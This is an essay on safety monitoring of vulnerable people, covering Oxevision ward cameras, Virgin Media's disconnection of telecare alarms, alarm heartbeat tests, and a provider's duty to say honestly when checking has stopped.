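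Harger, a lawyer interviewed in Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026), thinks "consent is not a cure-all". She argues that patients can meaningfully consent only to something that is clinically justified and properly explained. Without a good reason to film someone day and night, asking permission becomes a formality. Her view goes a little too far, because people can sensibly agree to an unproven aid if they are told it is unproven. A patient who hates being woken by a torch might prefer the camera on those terms.

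Her objection is stronger for patients who are detained. They can't go to another hospital if they dislike the camera, and the staff who ask for their consent may also influence when they can go out or go home. Patients may say yes to seem cooperative. To reduce that pressure, someone outside the ward team could ask for consent, and staff could ask again once the patient is less ill. Patients should also be able to switch the camera off without anyone recording it as a symptom.

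Opt-in consent doesn't prevent missed visits either. A patient who agrees to the camera may get fewer visits than one who refuses, although the policy entitles both to the same number. The trust could check for this by comparing how often staff observe each group in person. Staff also have to know when the system in a room is off, as with a sensor at home.

In December 2025 lawyers for families and campaigners asked the inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust safely halt the use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months, including on wards for older adults. On 20 October 2026 lawyers for bereaved families urged a suspension across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The maker replied that the system had helped staff respond to safety incidents. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*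 reports that Lampard had said she would make interim recommendations on any issue that might pose an urgent risk to patients. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have also asked the UK's data protection regulator to investigate whether the system handles patients' data lawfully.

A suspension should make little difference on a ward where staff already make every visit in person, apart from the loss of bed alerts for people at risk of falling. Where staff miss visits, it would remove the screen that makes this look acceptable, but it wouldn't add staff to make the visits. The inquiry would also need to recommend enough staff to do the checks.

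### How a ward differs from a home

On a ward, staff are close enough to go and look when a signal is unclear. The check takes a minute or two, and its main drawback is that it may embarrass a woman by interrupting her shower. In a private home, the same rule could send a relative across town, or police officers through the front door, each time a sensor failed to get a reading. The service should usually phone first, as in the Chinese schemes, but it should still treat the signal as unclear until somebody gets an answer.

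A hospital also has a duty to observe patients at risk, whether or not they want it. If a patient refuses Oxevision, nurses still check on her in person. An older woman who has the sensor removed at home may have nobody else to check on her. That makes her refusal riskier, but it doesn't give the provider a hospital's powers. If she has capacity, she can also refuse home visits.

For the same reason, Hart's death is a poor argument for overriding stop instructions. She hadn't asked anyone to stop checking on her. She had told staff she was taking a shower, and they failed to make a check they owed her. The equipment on her ward was on and had sent the alert, so her case doesn't justify a provider keeping a camera running in a competent woman's bedroom against her wishes.

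## Virgin Media: alarms cut off because customers did not reply

On Morgan-Rose Hart's ward, staff received the alert but did not act on it. Sometimes a call for help cannot reach anyone. Between August 2022 and December 2023, the British phone company Virgin Media disconnected customers who had telecare alarms (home alarms linked to a call centre) because they had not responded when it tried to move them to digital lines. Thousands of people had an alarm that couldn't call for help, and a call centre could easily have taken their silence as a sign that they were well.

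### How an alarm call gets through

The usual telecare alarm is a pendant with a base unit that plugs into the phone socket. When the wearer presses the button, the base unit dials an alarm receiving centre. The TEC Services Association (TSA), the trade body for British telecare, describes what happens next in its *Commissioner/Buyer Guidance* (2021). The unit and the centre exchange audible tones, like those of a phone keypad, for about 40 to 50 seconds. The operator learns from the tones what kind of alarm has gone off, so she knows that a fall detector has triggered even if nobody speaks. She then talks to the person through the base unit and, if necessary, sends a neighbour, a response team or an ambulance.

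If something disrupts the tones, the unit hangs up and tries again. Two or three attempts are not unusual, so a call can take over two minutes to connect. TSA put the failure rate on the old analogue network at 2.3% to 3.6%, with a small share of devices causing most of the failures.

British phone companies are replacing that network, which is decades old and short of spare parts, with lines that carry calls over broadband. The consumer organisation Which? reports that about 5.2 million residential customers were still on analogue lines in December 2024, and that the network is due to close in January 2027.

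A digital line can corrupt the alarm's tones. In *On hold*, a history of the switchover, Hamblin and Whitfield (2025) cite estimates that 5% or even 11% of telecare calls fail. In Falkirk, 1,200 calls in a single month failed to reach the centre or had poor sound. Somebody also has to plug the alarm into the new router, and in 2022 the government noted that no rule required the phone company's engineer to do it.

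Power cuts are another problem. The copper line carried its own electricity, but a router needs mains power. When the router loses power, even an alarm with a 24-hour battery cannot call for help unless it can also use a mobile network. The regulator, Ofcom, makes phone companies provide at least an hour of backup power for customers who depend on a landline to call the emergency services. But phone companies have no duty to keep telecare alarm calls working, because the alarms ring a monitoring centre rather than 999, according to DHSC and DSIT's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). This distinction is odd, because the industry says its centres resolve 95% to 97% of calls without 999.

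### What Ofcom found

Ofcom opened an investigation after Virgin Media reported several serious incidents involving telecare customers in November and December 2023. Ofcom (2025) announced on 1 December 2025 that the company had not properly identified and recorded which customers had telecare, so some of them missed the extra help they should have had. It also found that Virgin Media had disconnected customers it knew had telecare if they didn't engage with the switch, and their alarms couldn't reach a monitoring centre while they were disconnected.

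The disconnections are harder to excuse than the poor records. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) concludes that the company designed this approach "despite being reasonably aware of the risks". The company also had an obvious alternative, as DHSC's *Telecare stakeholder action plan* (2023) records that BT, a much larger landline company, was already excluding the telecare users it knew about from its bulk moves to digital lines.

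Virgin Media broke General Condition C5.2, which requires phone companies to publish and follow policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly, because it didn't follow its own policy. Ofcom fined it £23.8 million, reduced by 30% from £34 million because the company admitted liability and settled. The money goes to the Treasury. Ofcom made no finding on whether the company had also broken the separate rule on uninterrupted access to emergency services, because Ofcom gave priority to the treatment of telecare customers.

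The company later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to support them through the switch, but that is not the number it disconnected. Neither Ofcom nor the company has said exactly how many customers were affected or how long they were at risk, according to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*.

A customer who doesn't reply to a letter about her phone line hasn't asked anyone to turn off her alarm. She may be in hospital, have mistaken the letter for advertising, or be unable to understand it. Some of these are also reasons for having an alarm, so a rule that disconnects people who don't reply will probably disconnect many of those who most need the line. A customer may not find out that her alarm is off until she has fallen and pressed the button.

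Virgin Media has since reviewed its records by hand and stopped disconnecting telecare users who don't respond. It keeps contacting them instead, and is working with councils on what to do about anyone who still hasn't responded when the old network closes. It also signed a government charter under which no telecare user moves to a digital line until the phone company, the telecare provider or the customer confirms that a compatible alarm is working.

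More letters won't help someone who doesn't open them, and the company can't protect people it doesn't know about. Virgin Media O2, as the company is now called, ran a trial that combined data sharing with joint home visits. The shared data identified 191 telecare users, including 31 the company had not known about. About 90% of customers agreed to an appointment. This approach can still miss people who bought an alarm privately, because they may not be on any council's list.

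### What is known about the harm

Two Virgin Media customers died in 2023 after their alarms had stopped working. One died in June, six to eight days after the device failed, and the other in November, four to six days after, according to Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover*. Nobody has formally linked either death to the failure. Digital Health's *Digital Switchover paused after personal alarms failed* (2024) reports that the government's technology department had no information on whether the failures contributed to the deaths. Virgin Media said that it had no reason to believe they did and that both people had underlying health conditions.

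Later official statements don't settle whether the disconnections caused any deaths. The government's action plan mentions "a small number of fatalities" in incidents where devices didn't work properly after the switch, which gives the timing but not the cause. In a statement on the fine, TSA (2025) linked the issues to the two deaths. Ofcom's announcement doesn't mention any deaths and bases the penalty partly on potential harm, so the fine isn't evidence that the disconnections killed anyone.

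The customers' health conditions don't show that the failures were harmless either, since many people have an alarm because they are ill. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know whether each person tried to call for help and whether help would have come in time. The monitoring centre can't tell who tried to call, because it has no record of a button pressed on a dead line.

### Telling a quiet alarm from a dead one

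Hamblin and Whitfield cite industry figures of more than 50 million calls a year from about 1.8 million telecare users, an average of one call per user every 13 days. Some people, like KK in the 2012 capacity case, call far more often, so for most users a week without a call is normal. An operator who hears nothing from a user for a week can't tell whether she has been well or her line has been dead.

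On a supervised connection, the alarm sends messages at set intervals even when nothing is wrong. If one doesn't arrive, the provider knows something may have broken. TSA's *Digital Social Alarm Protocol Guidance* distinguishes between a heartbeat signal, which goes to the online system that manages the devices, and a test call, which goes to the monitoring centre itself. An alarm whose heartbeat signal gets through can still fail to reach the monitoring centre.

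| Check | How often | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat signal | Every few seconds or minutes | The alarm has power and a connection | A fault between the alarm and the monitoring centre |
| Data-only test call | Daily on digital alarms, every 28 days on analogue ones | The centre can receive the alarm's signal | A fault in the voice channel |
| Voice test with the user | Monthly | The operator and the user can hear each other | Anything that breaks before the next test |

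None of these checks shows whether the person is wearing the pendant.

If test calls are 28 days apart and a line goes dead just after one, the centre may not find out for four weeks. If the line fails at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a test falls due within six days of the failure is 6 in 28 (21%). With a daily test and a daily report of missed tests, as TSA recommends, the centre finds out within two days.

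Even two days is long by the industry's own standard. *The End-to-End Resilience of Technology Enabled Care Solutions* (Sadler, 2023) sets a maximum of 60 minutes for any single outage of a life-critical alarm service, and four hours for services such as welfare calls and medication reminders. A daily test is too infrequent to show whether a provider meets the 60-minute limit, but frequent heartbeats can, at least for the part of the chain they cover. Some burglar alarms report faults faster. Installers of one signalling unit test it by unplugging the phone line and confirming that the centre receives a fault signal after 120 seconds, according to a manual hosted by ManualsHive.

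Providers can't chase every missed heartbeat. If each of 10,000 alarms lost its connection briefly once a month, staff would get about 330 fault alerts a day. If nine in ten reconnected within half an hour, waiting that long would leave 33. TSA advises providers not to put fault alerts ahead of life-critical calls, but somebody does have to acknowledge and investigate them. A sensible order would be:

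1. Check whether other alarms nearby have stopped too, which would suggest a power cut or a network fault.
2. Phone the person on a different line, ask how she is, and ask whether she has unplugged or switched off anything.
3. If she doesn't answer, tell her chosen contact that the alarm isn't working and that nobody has been able to reach her.
4. Repair the connection or lend her a mobile alarm, and keep the case open until a test call succeeds.

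A lost connection is much weaker evidence of an emergency than a front door that has stayed shut, so it usually calls for a repair rather than an ambulance. Until it is repaired, she has no working alarm if she falls.

Asking users to test their own alarms helps, but it can repeat Virgin Media's mistake. According to the government's action plan, the provider Progress Lifeline made automated calls asking people who hadn't recently pressed their pendants to press them. About 60% responded, and 23% of those reported a problem with their equipment. Out of 1,000 people, that would be 138 reported faults and 400 people who didn't respond. The fault rate among the 400 may well be higher, because someone whose phone line is dead can't receive the call. The provider should count these 400 people's alarms as untested.

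### Dexcom and Philips: failures further along the chain

A heartbeat from the home can't reveal a fault between the provider and the people it is supposed to alert. Dexcom's glucose sensors send readings to the wearer's phone, and a sharing service passes them through the company's servers to "followers", such as the parents of a diabetic child. On 30 November 2019 the service failed, and followers stopped getting readings and alerts. The wearers' own devices still worked, but that was little help to a parent who relied on an alert to wake her if her child's glucose fell overnight. Dexcom first announced the problem on Facebook, hours after it began, and customers complained that it hadn't warned them directly.

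If a server fails, it may be unable to send an alert, so the follower's phone should track when the last reading arrived and sound an alarm if the next one is late. A home-monitoring app could do the same for a daughter.

Philips's mobile heart monitors send recordings from patients at home to a centre where technicians review dangerous rhythms and notify doctors. For about two years, the software failed to pass some of these events on to the technicians. Philips began a recall in late 2024 to correct the fault, and the US Food and Drug Administration put the recall in its most serious class. The agency listed reports of injuries and deaths, though such reports don't establish that the missed alerts caused the harm.

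Every monitor could have sent its heartbeat signals correctly throughout. A provider can catch this kind of fault only by sending a known dangerous recording through the whole system and confirming that a technician opens it. The equivalent test for home monitoring is a mock fall, announced in advance, that passes only if the daughter acknowledges the alert. The test would also show whether she has changed her number or muted the app.

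### The provider's duty once people rely on it

The law doesn't generally require anyone to check on a neighbour. But in the United States and England, someone who takes on a protective task can owe a duty to do it carefully, even if unpaid. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, they are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm came about because the other person relied on them.

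In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after a lighthouse's light went out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn them. A home alarm provider can use heartbeat signals to notice a failure, but it still has to warn the customer.

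An English case from 1922, *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway*, is closer to a quiet app. The railway company usually locked a gate at a level crossing when a train was coming, although it had no duty to. One day the gate was unlocked, and a man who knew about the practice walked through and was hit by a train. The judge held the company liable because people who know of such a practice will draw conclusions from it, and the company could have told them not to.

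Suppose a daughter used to phone her mother every evening but stopped because an assistant now checks on her. If the provider's system drops the mother's account without telling either of them, the mother loses both the assistant's checks and the phone calls. To win a claim, the family would have to show that the provider was careless, that the daughter would otherwise have phoned, and that the call would have brought help in time. The last point may be difficult to prove.

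A provider may be careless if it stops checking on someone and lets other people go on believing that it hasn't, even though obeying a stop instruction from a person with mental capacity is not careless in itself.

American alarm contracts commonly limit what a family can recover by stating that the company is not an insurer and capping damages at a small sum. Many courts enforce these caps in cases of ordinary negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), New York's highest court held that such a clause did not protect a fire-alarm company from a claim of gross negligence. A dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper after misunderstanding a phone call about whether its alarm was in service. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

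A provider can still define its service narrowly, as ElliQ's maker does by stating that the robot isn't an emergency device. Sadler would also require providers to show that customers understand how far they can rely on the service. That is a good rule, but the NFCC's *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement*, from Britain's fire chiefs, describes the sector as partly unregulated or subject only to voluntary accreditation.

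It is also hard to say who is responsible when a phone company, a manufacturer, a council and a monitoring centre each run part of the system. Virgin Media pointed out that it hadn't supplied the alarms of the two customers who died, and complained that councils and telecare companies were slow to engage. Hamblin and Whitfield conclude that organisations sharing responsibility have so far deflected blame. Sadler proposes naming one person or organisation to answer for the whole system, which would at least give relatives someone to call.

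### Telling people that checking has stopped

When a person chooses to switch off a channel, the provider should record that separately from a fault. Otherwise staff may mistake her decision for a fault and turn the sensor back on, or leave her without a working alarm because they think she switched it off.

| Channel | What her contact's app should show | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
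| Working | When it last passed a test | Nothing |
| Off at her request | "Off since Tuesday" if she has agreed to share that, otherwise "no current information" | Stop chasing faults on that channel and keep the others running |
| Connection lost | When the provider last received a signal | Phone her, then her contact, and arrange a repair |

The assistant should tell the monitored person what has changed before it tells anyone else. If the woman in the kitchen ends the daily questions, the assistant could reply, "I've stopped the questions. The bathroom sensor is still on and will alert Anna if you fall." She then knows what protection she has left and can correct the assistant if she wanted the sensor off too.

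Her daughter, Anna, needs to know only what she can no longer rely on. A suitable message would be, "The daily questions have ended. Hearing nothing from us no longer means that your mother has answered." It gives no reason or health details. As with an alert, the provider should phone Anna if she doesn't acknowledge the message. The best time to agree on this kind of notice is at installation, before anyone is annoyed.

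If Anna's mother never agreed to the notice and now refuses it, the provider shouldn't send it, but it shouldn't leave a green tick on Anna's screen either. Showing "No current information" instead will probably make Anna guess what has happened, so her mother would lose some privacy. A false tick would be worse, because Anna might rely on it and decide not to visit.
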